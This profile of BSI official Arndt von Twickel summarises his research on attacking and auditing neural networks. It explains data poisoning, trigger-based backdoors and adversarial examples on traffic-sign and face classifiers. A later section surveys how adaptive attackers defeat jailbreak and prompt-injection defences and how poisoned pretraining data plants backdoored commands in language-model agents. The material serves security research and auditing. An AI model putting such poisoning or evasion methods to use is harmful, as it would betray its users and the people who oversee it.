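# Arndt von Twickel: from neural control of walking robots to AI security at Germany's BSI

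## Career and present post

Arndt von Twickel heads the division for transport and Industry 4.0 at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI), the federal cybersecurity authority in Bonn. He trained in neurobiology and robotics, and his doctoral thesis is on neural networks that make simulated stick insects and six-legged robots walk. He joined the BSI in 2018, worked there on biometrics, artificial intelligence and the security of cars, and took over the division in early 2023. The dates of his BSI posts come from a short speaker biography, the Intercharge Network Conference's *Dr. Arndt von Twickel*. The rest of the public record is mostly his thesis, papers and talk slides.

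### Neural networks, training and information security

A neural network is a system of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a signal of its own. The network's behaviour therefore depends on those strengths. The walking networks are small enough to print in full. In *Embodied Modular Neural Control of Walking in Stick Insects*, von Twickel (2012) uses about thirty units for a single leg and lists every connection strength, between -32 and +32, in an appendix. A network that recognises faces or traffic signs can have millions of connections, too many to set by hand.

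Training is the automatic search for connection strengths that work. In the usual method, a program shows the network many examples with known answers, measures the errors and adjusts the strengths slightly to reduce them, over and over. Evolutionary robotics, which von Twickel used for many of his controllers, works without such examples. A program randomly varies a population of networks, lets each one drive a simulated leg, and keeps and varies those that make it walk best. With either method, nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, and for a large network the rule is hard to work out afterwards.

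Information security protects data, and the systems that handle them, from people who want to read, change or block them. Its three main goals are called confidentiality, integrity and availability. Engineers distinguish security from safety, the protection against accidents, because security must account for an opponent who looks for the weakest spot. German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both. The two are hard to separate in a car, where a camera system that misreads a stop sign is dangerous whether rain or a saboteur caused the mistake.

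### Bonn, Cologne and the doctorate

The earliest work that von Twickel lists is his 2004 diploma thesis at the University of Bonn, on obstacle perception by scorpions and robots. (The German *Diplom* was roughly equivalent to a master's degree.) The thesis's subtitle, "from biology to robotics via physical simulation and evolving neural networks", also fairly describes his work over the next eight years.

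He had two supervisors for the doctorate, from quite different fields: Ansgar Büschges, a neurobiologist, and Frank Pasemann, a theoretical physicist. With Pasemann he published his first conference paper on walking controllers in 2005 and a longer journal article in 2007. Büschges joined them for a 2011 article that turned findings from stick insect neurobiology into a working network for one leg. In his acknowledgements von Twickel credits the combination of the two perspectives as a constant source of motivation, and thanks the research groups around his supervisors:

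- the former INDY team at Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute for applied research in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn
- the neurocybernetics department in Osnabrück
- the animal physiology laboratory in Cologne

He also mentions joint work with a neurorobotics laboratory in Berlin and a three-month fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study there. The acknowledgements give no dates or job titles for any of these places, so they are weak evidence of who employed him, though good evidence of whom he worked with.

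Von Twickel's doctorate is from the University of Cologne. He signed the declaration that the thesis was his own work on 1 March 2011 and passed the oral examination on 6 April 2011, with Büschges, Pasemann and Silvia Gruhn as examiners. Bibliographies give the date as 2012 because the title page of the published version says March 2012. German universities generally require candidates to publish the thesis before they may use the title, which probably explains most of the delay. He also updated at least the references before publication, since they include an article of his own that appeared in 2012. By then his controllers could produce six-legged walking in simulation, and some of them had run on a real robot.

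### The years from 2012 to 2018

There is almost no record of his next six years. According to his Intercharge Network Conference biography, before joining the BSI he was a researcher and lecturer in neurobiology, neuroinformatics and robotics at several research institutions. The biography gives no institution names or dates, so some or even all of this work may predate his doctorate.

A computer science bibliography titled *Arndt von Twickel* lists eight entries from 2005 to 2012 and eight from 2020 to 2023, but none in between, so it gives little evidence of what he did in those years. It covers only computer science, so it may omit articles in biology journals, and it would not include unpublished work.

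Von Twickel's employers between 2012 and 2018 are unknown, but he may well have taken up biometrics and face recognition in those years. The biography lists both as part of his research background, along with neurorobotics and evolutionary robotics, but neither appears in the titles of his papers up to 2012. Earlier work on biometrics, the recognition of people by bodily features such as the face or fingerprint, would also help explain why the BSI first assigned him to that field. However, the biography does not separate his earlier research from his research at the BSI clearly enough to settle this.

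### At the BSI from 2018

The BSI dates from January 1991. In *Towards Secure AI Systems*, presented at a conference in Brussels, von Twickel (2023) gave its mission as shaping information security "through prevention, detection and reaction for government, business and society". The BSI advises federal bodies, writes technical guidelines and certifies products. Large operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, must regularly prove to it that their systems are protected according to the state of the art.

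Von Twickel started there as a technical officer and project manager, working on biometrics, AI and automotive security. In 2022 he belonged to the unit for evaluation methods for eID technologies in digitalisation. (An eID, or electronic identity, lets people prove electronically who they are.) The Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences page *Institute for Safety and Security Research (ISF)* lists the same unit for Ralph Breithaupt, who wrote two biometrics papers with him in 2020 and 2021. Von Twickel was therefore probably already in the unit by about 2020, but it is not documented whether he joined it when he arrived in 2018.

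Both papers are routine work for such a unit. *Vereinbarkeit von Biometrieforschung und Datenschutz* (von Twickel, Breuer and Breithaupt, 2020) examines how biometrics research can be reconciled with data protection law, a practical problem for anyone who needs real people's faces and fingerprints to test a scanner. *On the Effectiveness of Impedance-Based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Kolberg, Gläsner et al., 2021), which von Twickel co-authored, studies a fingerprint reader that also measures electrical impedance. The extra measurement is meant to detect presentation attacks, in which somebody holds a fake finger against the sensor.

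Tests of this kind take a lot of effort because testers cannot tell from a scanner's design how secure it will be in use. They have to try it on many people and with many forgeries, and start again after every significant change to the hardware or software. In November 2021 the BSI and the university opened a centre in Sankt Augustin for this purpose. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 400 people who returned there for regular measurements over two and a half years. Breithaupt is a co-author, but von Twickel is not, and no source connects him with running the centre.

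He began working on AI in general in the same period, with a 2020 paper on how attackers can exploit neural networks and a 2021 study of traffic sign recognition. He did at least part of this work in a unit whose name does not mention AI.

### The transport division

Since early 2023 von Twickel has led a division (*Referat*), the basic working unit of a German federal authority. In June 2023 it was DI 23, "Cybersecurity for Intelligent Transport Systems and Industry 4.0". By 2026 it was D 23, "Transport and Industry 4.0". He appears to have kept the same job while the division was renamed. A 2025 paper by Schulz and colleagues lists its BSI authors under "Directorate General D Digitisation and Identities", so the "I" was probably dropped from labels across the whole directorate.

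The division's older label places it in section DI 2, which the BSI describes as planning cybersecurity for the government's digitalisation projects, including energy, smart homes, healthcare, finance, intelligent transport systems and Industry 4.0. The same description assigns the evaluation of eID technologies to a different section, so his promotion seems to have moved him to another part of the directorate and out of biometrics.

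Industry 4.0 is the German catchword for factories whose machines exchange data over networks, and intelligent transport systems do something similar for vehicles and roads. According to the Intercharge Network Conference biography, the division is responsible for cybersecurity as both of these fields digitalise, and it has the following duties:

- analysis of vulnerabilities and incidents
- technical projects on new vehicle and infrastructure technologies
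- development of technical guidelines and testing requirements

A BSI technical guideline sets security requirements for a class of products or systems. TR-03164, a guideline for intelligent transport systems, already existed in 2022, before he took over. AI is not on the list of duties, but it is part of the work because vehicles increasingly depend on neural networks to perceive the road.

### How the BSI organises its AI work

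Many teams at the BSI work on AI, according to the authority's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*. The page divides the field into the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and attacks that use AI. For example, a team of BSI cryptographers, with the help of AI methods, won two individual disciplines of an international contest on the security of cryptographic hardware in 2018, and the whole contest in 2020.

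The definition of AI on that page is also broad. It covers machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics, and it treats any software or hardware as an AI system if it uses these techniques to perceive its surroundings and pursue goals with some autonomy. A robot that walks under the control of an evolved network seems to qualify, so by the BSI's definition von Twickel was working on AI long before 2018.

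In 2019 the BSI set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate the criteria, methods and tools that auditors need for AI systems, and to answer the federal government's questions about AI. Its first product was a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. Sources disagree somewhat about how far the BSI's interest in AI extends. The centre's remit includes fairness and non-discrimination, but in his 2023 slides von Twickel listed ethics and user acceptance as not relevant to the BSI, and performance, robustness, security, safety and explainability as relevant. He did not explain in the slides where fairness falls.

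The units with AI in their names are in Saarbrücken, some 150 kilometres from Bonn. The BSI has had a site on Saarland University's campus since 2021, and Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, puts its staff at about 30. One unit there covers security in AI, and another covers evaluation methods and technical support for digital consumer protection in AI. According to Kühn, the BSI's AI portfolio includes policy and strategy, new threats to AI systems, attacks carried out with AI, techniques for making AI explainable, and cooperation with other countries.

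It also includes developing audit criteria, methods and tools for AI, where the boundary with von Twickel's division is unclear. He described the same task in nearly the same words in Brussels in 2023, when he already headed the transport division but was speaking about the approach of the BSI as a whole. His slides suggest that some projects deal with the fundamentals of AI security and others with a single field of use, such as mobility, biometrics or healthcare. If so, his division would supply the knowledge of vehicles and Saarbrücken the general methods, though no published document sets this out. No source places von Twickel in either Saarbrücken unit or in the Centre of Excellence, now or earlier.

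Von Twickel's biography mentions no role in the German AI security institute, which was launched on 31 August 2026. According to AIDAQ's *Luise Kranich*, the BSI's speaker on a panel about building such an institute was the head of the agency's department for technology strategy and information technology. That department is separate from the directorate that contains the transport division.

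## How neural networks can be attacked and defended

In March 2020 von Twickel and two BSI colleagues released *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a review of known attacks on neural networks and defences against them. It contains no new experiments, so it is best read as a summary of what specialists knew that year. Christian Berghoff and von Twickel are listed on the first page as equal contributors. In the acknowledgements, the three thank Frank Pasemann, von Twickel's doctoral supervisor, for discussions. A revised version appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Big Data* in July 2020.

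Earlier surveys had mostly dealt with the trained network. Berghoff and colleagues also covered the steps that lead up to it and the larger IT system it runs in.

### Written rules and trained networks

Von Twickel and his co-authors divide AI into symbolic and connectionist AI. In symbolic AI, people write a human-readable model of the problem, such as a decision tree, and the program uses it to make decisions. Connectionist AI, chiefly neural networks, learns its behaviour from data.

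The article is about connectionist AI. It treats symbolic AI as ordinary software, which existing security methods can handle. An examiner can look for a faulty rule in a rule-based system, but not in a trained network.

Rule-based systems are sometimes the better choice. On data in tables, as in finance or health care, decision trees and rule lists outperform complex networks in most cases, according to the authors. These simpler models cannot match networks on images and speech, so a carmaker that wants a camera to recognise traffic signs has to accept a system that people cannot interpret. As a rule of thumb, the authors recommend the least complex model that solves the problem well enough.

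### Confidentiality, availability and integrity

Attackers can target any of the three main goals of information security. An attack on confidentiality might extract patients' data from a medical AI system. One on availability might make a spam filter block legitimate messages, and one on integrity might make a system give a specific wrong answer. (The authors concede in a footnote that the usage is loose: the spam filter also fails because its answers are wrong, only on a larger scale.)

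The article concentrates on integrity because its authors were mainly interested in computer vision for vehicles and biometric checks. An attacker who makes a sign classifier misread a stop sign can cause a crash, but would gain little by stealing its training pictures.

### A traffic-sign classifier from planning to operation

Real development is full of detours and repetition. The authors simplify it to five phases and return several times to the example of traffic signs. Each phase has weak points:

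- In planning, the developers decide which signs the network must recognise, how accurately and how fast. They often choose a ready-made network to build on, and a software framework. Either may already contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on later.
- In data collection, they gather pictures of signs and label each one. Some labels will be wrong (up to 30% in some data sets), the pictures may not match what a car meets on the road, and an attacker may have slipped in manipulated ones.
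- In training, an intruder could change the data, the training settings or the connection strengths themselves, especially if the developers use rented computers. Such an intruder needs extensive access, so ordinary IT security is the main protection.
- In evaluation, the developers try the network on pictures it has not seen. A good score is no proof of correctness, because the network may rely on an accidental pattern. The authors' illustration is a set of yield-sign photographs that carry the same text tag, which the network uses in place of the sign.
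- In operation, the classifier receives pictures from a camera and passes its results to other parts of the car. An attacker can tamper with the hardware or the surrounding software, or alter what the camera sees.

Most of these weak points also exist in other software. Only two kinds of attack are specific to AI: poisoning attacks, which manipulate the training data, and adversarial attacks, which manipulate the input to the finished network.

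### The stop sign with the yellow note

The article illustrates poisoning with a stop sign. An attacker adds manipulated pictures to the training set that show stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them but are labeled "speed limit 100". During training, the network learns to associate the combination of stop sign and note with a limit of 100 km/h.

The developers then test the network on ordinary stop signs and speed limit signs, and it classifies all of them correctly. After they install it in a car, anyone who sticks a yellow note on a real stop sign can make the network classify it as a 100 km/h speed limit sign.

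Tests don't reveal the backdoor because the trigger, here the note, hardly ever occurs in natural pictures. Cruder poisoning, which makes the network worse overall, is easier to notice because it lowers the test score. But an attacker who spoils only the recognition of stop signs affects just a small part of the test set. Backdoors also threaten biometrics. An attacker could use a special pair of sunglasses as the trigger, so that a face recognition system identifies any wearer as one chosen person.

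### Adversarial attacks

In an adversarial attack, the attacker alters a picture so that the trained network misclassifies it, without tampering with the training. The change is often too small for a person to see, but it can be obvious if no human is likely to look at the data, as with network traffic.

An attacker who knows the network's connection strengths can calculate which changes to a picture will have the most effect. Keeping the connection strengths secret gives limited protection, because a picture that fools one network often fools another with a similar task, even if the two differ in design. Researchers call this transferability. It allows an attacker to prepare the picture on a substitute network.

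Real signs are harder to attack than image files. The viewing angle, dirt on the sensor, temperature and quirks of the hardware all interfere with the attack, and nobody can simulate them completely. Still, by 2020 several research groups had shown that physical attacks can work.

### Why networks have these weaknesses

The paper's first explanation is the number of possible inputs. One common network of the time takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value, each picture has 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits. Training therefore covers almost none of the 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible pictures.

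The network divides the enormous space of possible pictures into classes, but its boundaries only approximate the true ones. Adversarial pictures lie in the regions where the two sets of boundaries differ. Ordinary pictures rarely fall there, but attackers can search for these regions efficiently, so a high score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of security.

Berghoff and colleagues compare this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other. A slight change to the drawing can make people favour one view. The comparison is imperfect because the drawing, unlike a stop sign, is ambiguous.

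Neural networks are also vulnerable to attack because they depend on data. Collecting pictures is expensive and restricted by data protection law, so developers often use data sets and pre-trained networks from others. They cannot check a large network by looking inside it, because people cannot read it, so they can notice an attack only when the network behaves wrongly.

Berghoff and colleagues call these properties "root causes" in the March version and "key factors" in the July version. The later term seems more accurate, because researchers were still offering different explanations for adversarial attacks, including the size of the input space and fragile patterns in the training data.

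### Defences at several levels

Berghoff and colleagues judge defences by Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how its protection works. Defences published by 2020 did poorly by that standard, because adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust to it, might get round any one of them. The researchers therefore regard protection inside the network as a last line of defence and want other measures in front of it.

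| Level | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | New rules, or guidance on how existing law applies to AI | Deters attackers but cannot stop them |
| Organisation | Background checks on developers; a guard who watches several biometric gates | A fully self-driving car has no human to ask |
| Development records | Digital signatures for data, networks and training steps | No help if the original data were already bad |
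| Redundancy | Several different networks vote, and disagreement raises an alarm | One altered picture may fool them all |
| Network | Adversarial training, which adds attack pictures to the training data | Helps against particular kinds of attack |
| Explanation | Heat maps of the pixels that influenced a decision | Attackers can manipulate the explanations too |

Heat maps could in principle expose the yellow note. If an examiner groups the maps for all pictures that the network classifies as "speed limit 100", the manipulated stop signs should form a small cluster of their own. The BSI has since become cautious about such explanation methods. In connection with a 2025 white paper, it describes their secure and reliable use in assessments as questionable.

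Defending at several levels makes sense partly because an attacker who has an easier way to the same goal will probably take it. A person who wants to cause an accident can simply remove the stop sign, without attacking the network. Imperfect measures are therefore still useful if they make attacks harder. Attacks on the network also become more attractive once defenders have blocked the easier methods.

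### Whether the layers add up to a guarantee

Berghoff and colleagues conclude that only a combination of measures can achieve "a minimum level of IT security". They do not define that level or offer a way to calculate how effective a combination is. They acknowledge relying on intuition when they argue that redundancy, in the form of different networks trained on different data, should lower an attacker's chances.

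Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out what such a calculation needs. Suppose that two safeguards examine the same inputs, and that they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each safeguard misses 10% and their failures are unrelated (ρ = 0), 1% of attacks get through. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 5.5%. Separate tests of the two safeguards cannot distinguish these cases.

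Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two older language models. Estimates based on the individual safeguards understated how many attacks got through all seven together in every comparison precise enough to tell. The combined safeguards also refused 83% of harmless test requests, against an estimate of 60%. On the main model, one safeguard provided most of the protection. It cut the success rate of one attack method from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. A second attack method still got past it 19% of the time. The effect of combined defences can therefore be measured, but this result covers only one combination of safeguards, one model and one kind of attacker.

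The 2020 article reports few practically usable results from formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system works correctly, and calls it "unclear whether it will ever be possible" to certify an arbitrary AI system. Guarantees might remain probabilistic. The July version adds that developers can use networks proven to be robust under the conditions of a specific use, where such networks exist. Signed development records can also show with high probability that nobody poisoned the data after it left its source, if that source is trustworthy and an examiner can see a sample of the originals.

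For everything else the authors suggest small modules that are easier to check, and perhaps a test for AI systems comparable to a driving test. The comparison fits safety better than security, because learner drivers don't face an opponent who has studied their weaknesses. The authors also consider banning AI from particularly critical uses if it cannot reach an acceptable level of risk. Von Twickel returns to the idea of a test in his later work on audits.

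### Adaptive attackers since 2020

The article's pessimism about single defences has held up well. For image classifiers, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which researchers proposed defences and others broke them. In one evaluation of thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020, all were broken. Adversarial training still works to a degree, but it lowers accuracy on normal pictures and does not protect against other kinds of attack. Some mathematical guarantees exist, but they typically cover only changes even smaller than those people fail to notice.

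Much of the newer evidence concerns language models. Attackers try to get a model to ignore its restrictions (a jailbreak) or hide instructions in a text that it will process (a prompt injection). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When attackers adapted to the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem, but Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters against unsophisticated attackers.

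This is a problem for layered defence if all the layers are neural networks. Berghoff and colleagues had asked for measures outside the AI system, and early results for such measures are better. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested fixed rules that limit what an AI agent may do, whatever its model has read. The rules cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The test was small, with one weak model and one attack template, and Narisetty and colleagues do not regard it as proof of robustness.

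*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division in a test of its own design. All twelve adaptive attempts to authorise a forbidden action failed, as a proof had predicted. General protection against injected instructions had no such proof, and it fell from 94% to 87% when the attackers adapted. Adaptive tests of agents that browse the web are still limited in scope, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

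### Poisoning since 2020

The 2020 article now looks too optimistic about one aspect of poisoning. According to the article, the chance of targeted tampering "may be very small" when developers collect public data themselves. But language models train on huge amounts of public web text, and in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated from simulations that planted comments could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a typical collection, roughly twice Wikipedia's share.

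Attackers may need far less poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion connection strengths. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Training on more clean data therefore did not raise the number of poisoned documents needed, at least for this simple behaviour.

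The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depends on the task. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 attempts to plant one while adapting a finished model for use as an agent. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but there too success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

Unlike the study by Souly and colleagues, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and kept all later training clean. With the more effective of two triggers, their largest model, with 4 billion connection strengths, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. It scored as well as a clean model on ordinary capability tests,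 just as the classifier with the yellow-note backdoor passes its evaluation.

The backdoor became stronger as the models grew. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with a milder manipulation, a preference for one brand over another. After later training on clean data, larger models kept less of that preference. The two results may not conflict, because Graf and colleagues used smaller models, with at most 1.3 billion connection strengths, and planted a preference rather than a fixed command. It is also uncertain how far any of these figures apply to traffic-sign classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures.

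Both groups recommend paying closer attention to where training data come from, as Berghoff and colleagues did in 2020. Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can catch every poisoned document and think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect.

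## Testing and auditing AI in vehicles

In their 2020 article, von Twickel and his colleagues suggested a kind of driving test for AI systems. The same year, the BSI began trying out such tests on traffic-sign classifiers with ETH Zurich and its spin-off LatticeFlow. By 2023 this work had produced a draft procedure for auditors, with 50 requirements and a trial audit.

### Robustness of two traffic-sign classifiers

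In *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), Berghoff, Bielik, von Twickel and two colleagues examined two neural networks that sort pictures of German traffic signs into 43 classes. Both networks used the same public collection of 39,209 training pictures and 12,630 test pictures. The "pre-trained" network had already learned to recognise other objects and classified 99.0% of the undisturbed test pictures correctly. The "self-trained" network, which was smaller, had no prior training and worked with much coarser pictures, classified 97.4% correctly.

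The researchers then altered the test pictures by adding noise, changing individual pixels, rotating, shifting, rescaling or blurring the signs, and varying brightness and colour. They set a limit for each type of change, such as rotation by up to 15 degrees. A picture counts as robust only if the network classifies every variation within the limit correctly. The robustness score is the share of robust pictures among those that the network classified correctly when unaltered. In practice, a program searches for a variation that the network misclassifies. Finding one proves that the picture is not robust, but the search can miss some, so a picture that passes may still not be robust.

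Both networks scored at least 93.9% on pictures altered by random speckle, rotation or uniform changes in brightness or hue. They did much worse when every pixel could change slightly and independently. The self-trained network was then robust on about half of the pictures and the pre-trained network on virtually none, although the pre-trained network was more accurate on normal pictures.

The networks were also less robust to disturbances closer to those in real traffic. Their scores dropped when some parts of a sign became brighter and others darker, as happens with reflections, and a single sticker on the sign fooled them on most pictures.

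Combining disturbances can cause additional failures. In one example, 94.7% of the pictures were robust to shifting, 93.0% to rescaling, and 85.5% to both together. The two single tests could therefore reveal failures in at most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of the pictures, while the combined test revealed them in 14.5%. If the single and combined tests used the same limits, at least 2.2% of the pictures were robust to each disturbance alone but not to both together, and an examiner who tests disturbances one at a time would miss these failures.

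Berghoff and colleagues had trained both networks with very limited resources and expected carmakers' own models to be more robust on average. They also tested mainly natural disturbances and expected specialised attacks to lower the scores further. They still called it "audacious" to use such brittle models where safety or security is at stake, and wanted compulsory test criteria.

### From existing standards to 50 requirements

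An examiner cannot tell from a robustness score whether a network is good enough for the road unless someone has set a requirement. The existing vehicle standards were written for conventional software and gave little guidance on what that requirement should be. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by failures in electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by the shortcomings of a system that works as designed, and by foreseeable misuse. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity, and ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering involved.

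In 2022 the BSI started AIMobilityAuditPrep, a project it commissioned from the car parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT. According to Hammerschmidt's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, the partners wanted to develop a modular technical guideline in the medium term, which could also serve as a basis for international vehicle rules.

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, a 2023 conference paper by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, presents the results. Von Twickel is one of eight authors, and the paper credits the main contribution to Thora Markert of TÜViT and Fabian Woitschek of ZF. The trade site B2B Cyber Security quotes him as the BSI's project manager, so he probably steered the work for the client rather than running the experiments.

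The team picked out the parts of the standards that mattered for AI and reworded or added to them. For example, ISO 26262 recommends comparing software's design model with the finished code. Because a trained network has no such model, the team turned the recommendation into a requirement to explain the network's decisions, so that an examiner can compare them with what the developers intended.

The full list has 50 requirements and best practices on performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. Some apply to the whole vehicle system and others only to its AI part. Fairness and privacy are left for future research.

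An auditor selects requirements by risk, using a scale from ISO 26262 that runs from ASIL A, the lowest level, to ASIL D, the highest. The level depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well they can control it and how badly it could injure them. The list shows how strongly each requirement is recommended at each level.

### The choice of a trial case

Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten uses of AI in vehicles by five criteria:

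- relevance to safety
- complexity
- how easily somebody could attack the AI
- the resources needed to build an example
- how far the results would carry over to other uses

They dropped route planning, driver monitoring and the prediction of other road users' behaviour, mainly because attacks on them seemed unrealistic. Collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation typically need larger models, and fewer data sets are available for them.

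The remaining candidates were lane keeping, the detection of road users, and the traffic-sign assistant, which shows the driver the signs that currently apply. The team chose the assistant because it was the simplest and cheapest to test. It was also the least relevant to safety, since it only informs the driver and does not brake or steer. Starting there was reasonable for a first trial, but the trial gives little evidence of how hard it would be to audit a collision avoidance system.

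For the audit, the team assumed the lowest risk level, ASIL A, because an automated car might one day use the recognised signs to regulate its speed. They trained ResNet-18, a common type of network, on the same collection of German signs as in the 2021 study, but this time without adding artificially altered pictures. According to von Twickel's 2023 slides, the network reached a standard accuracy of over 99%.

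### How a requirement becomes a verdict

For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies any missing parameters, describes the procedure, and then gives a verdict of pass or fail. The procedure is either a measurement or an inspection of evidence such as documents and program code.

One requirement reads, "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." This is too vague to test, so the team had to decide what to measure, which bad conditions to try and how many errors to allow. They chose to measure accuracy in heavy rain, with a threshold of 90%, and used a program to draw rain onto the pictures. As an alternative worst case, they used a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which changes a picture in many small steps, each calculated to increase the network's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

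| Requirement | Specification in the trial | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 pictures right (78.72%) | Failed |
| The same requirement | Accuracy above 90% under a PGD attack | 552 of 2,580 pictures right (21.40%) | Failed |
| Independent data sets for training, testing and evaluation | None needed | Code shows three separate data sets | Passed |
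| Explained decisions | Decisions depend on the sign's figure, colour or shape | Heat maps highlight the centre of the picture | Passed |

The network needed at least 2,323 correct answers to pass. It fell 292 short in the rain and 1,771 short under attack. Chance doesn't explain either shortfall, because the sampling error with 2,580 pictures is less than two percentage points.

### Thresholds and their justification

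The verdicts depend heavily on the threshold. If the team had required 75% in heavy rain, the network would have passed with the same 2,031 correct answers. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the 90% as an example to demonstrate the procedure, based on the schematic assumption that a driver assistant is still reliable enough at that level. For a real product, experts in the field would have to justify the number, which could change with the car's operating conditions, its degree of automation and the safeguards around the network.

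The experts would also have to judge whether the simulated rain looks enough like real rain. This matters as much as the threshold, because heavier drops would lower the accuracy and lighter ones would raise it. They would have to judge whether the attack is realistic too. The team gave it a budget of 0.3, and if that refers to colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, as is common, people could easily see the changes. The attack also altered image files directly, whereas Alagarswamy and colleagues consider attacks on real signs the larger threat and the more important test.

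Even without an agreed threshold, a fail shows that accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in simulated rain, which an auditor would not have learned from the standard test. But the network tested was a demonstration, not a product on sale, and had no training for bad weather. The rain test is also labelled "worst case" although it measures average accuracy under one kind of rain, whereas the 2021 study counted a picture as a failure if any variation within the limits fooled the network.

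The passing results are more doubtful than the failing ones. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn that images from the same video scene must not be split across data sets, because the network would then be tested on images nearly identical to ones it has already seen. They do not describe how they checked for this. They state in the paper that the data sets are independent, while von Twickel writes more cautiously in his slides that they "appear independent".

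For the explanations, the team looked at heat maps for 60 pictures of each class. Another program crops each picture around the sign before the classifier receives it, so almost anything in the centre is part of the sign or stuck to it. A heat map that highlights the centre would therefore look much the same if the network relied on a sticker there. In 2025 the BSI raised doubts about such explanations, partly for experts on the committees that work out how to apply the EU's AI Act, and those doubts also apply to this test.

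### The certification readiness matrix

The trial covered three of the 50 requirements. The BSI, TÜV-Verband (the association of Germany's technical inspection companies) and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI had earlier tried to estimate how much of an AI system could be audited. Their white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), proposed a "certification readiness matrix".

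The rows of the matrix are the phases of an AI system's life, plus the organisation, the use and the physical surroundings in which it operates. The columns are seven technical aspects: security, safety, performance, robustness, explainability, traceability and risk management. Each cell gets a score from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (auditors can check everything).

The example matrix in the white paper summarises ten talks at a workshop in Berlin in October 2021. Its authors scored each talk and kept the highest score for each cell. Traceability, risk management and partly performance scored highest, because auditors can adapt methods they already use for other software. Security, safety, robustness and explainability scored lowest. The authors thought a breakthrough to full auditability was unlikely in the near future.

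These scores are weak evidence. They are based on experience and intuition, and the paper warns readers not to overrate them. Keeping only the highest score for each cell also makes the overall results look better. One cell may reflect a medical app and the next a car camera, so no single system necessarily did well in all of them.

One of the talks described a lane-keeping system whose control network had only 19 neurons, modelled on circuits in a threadworm. Its developers could identify what each neuron contributed to a driving decision. The network resembles von Twickel's walking controllers in size and inspiration, although a larger network processes the camera images first.

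Von Twickel is one of the white paper's 21 authors, who are listed alphabetically, and the only person from the BSI among its three named contacts. This suggests that he coordinated the BSI's share of the work, but it does not show who invented the matrix. The authors planned to work out proper scoring rules within a year. In June 2023, just after that year had ended, von Twickel still presented the 2022 version. He suggested drawing up several matrices so that users could compare applications and follow progress over time.

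### Von Twickel's position in 2023

On 7 June 2023 von Twickel spoke in Brussels at the AI conference of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. He argued that auditors must consider an AI system as part of a larger system in a particular use case. For example, an attacker can project a speed limit sign onto the wall of a building. A classifier that recognises the sign has, strictly speaking, made no mistake, but the car still has to work out from the context that the sign is not real. The BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes this kind of attack as an indirect threat to AI systems.

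If every use of AI is different, writing separate rules for each would be a lot of work. Von Twickel therefore proposed a modular catalogue of requirements with matching test tools. Teams would develop both by alternating between a general model of AI and concrete uses in different fields. He also wanted shared data, scenario collections and simulations, without which auditors could hardly compare their results.

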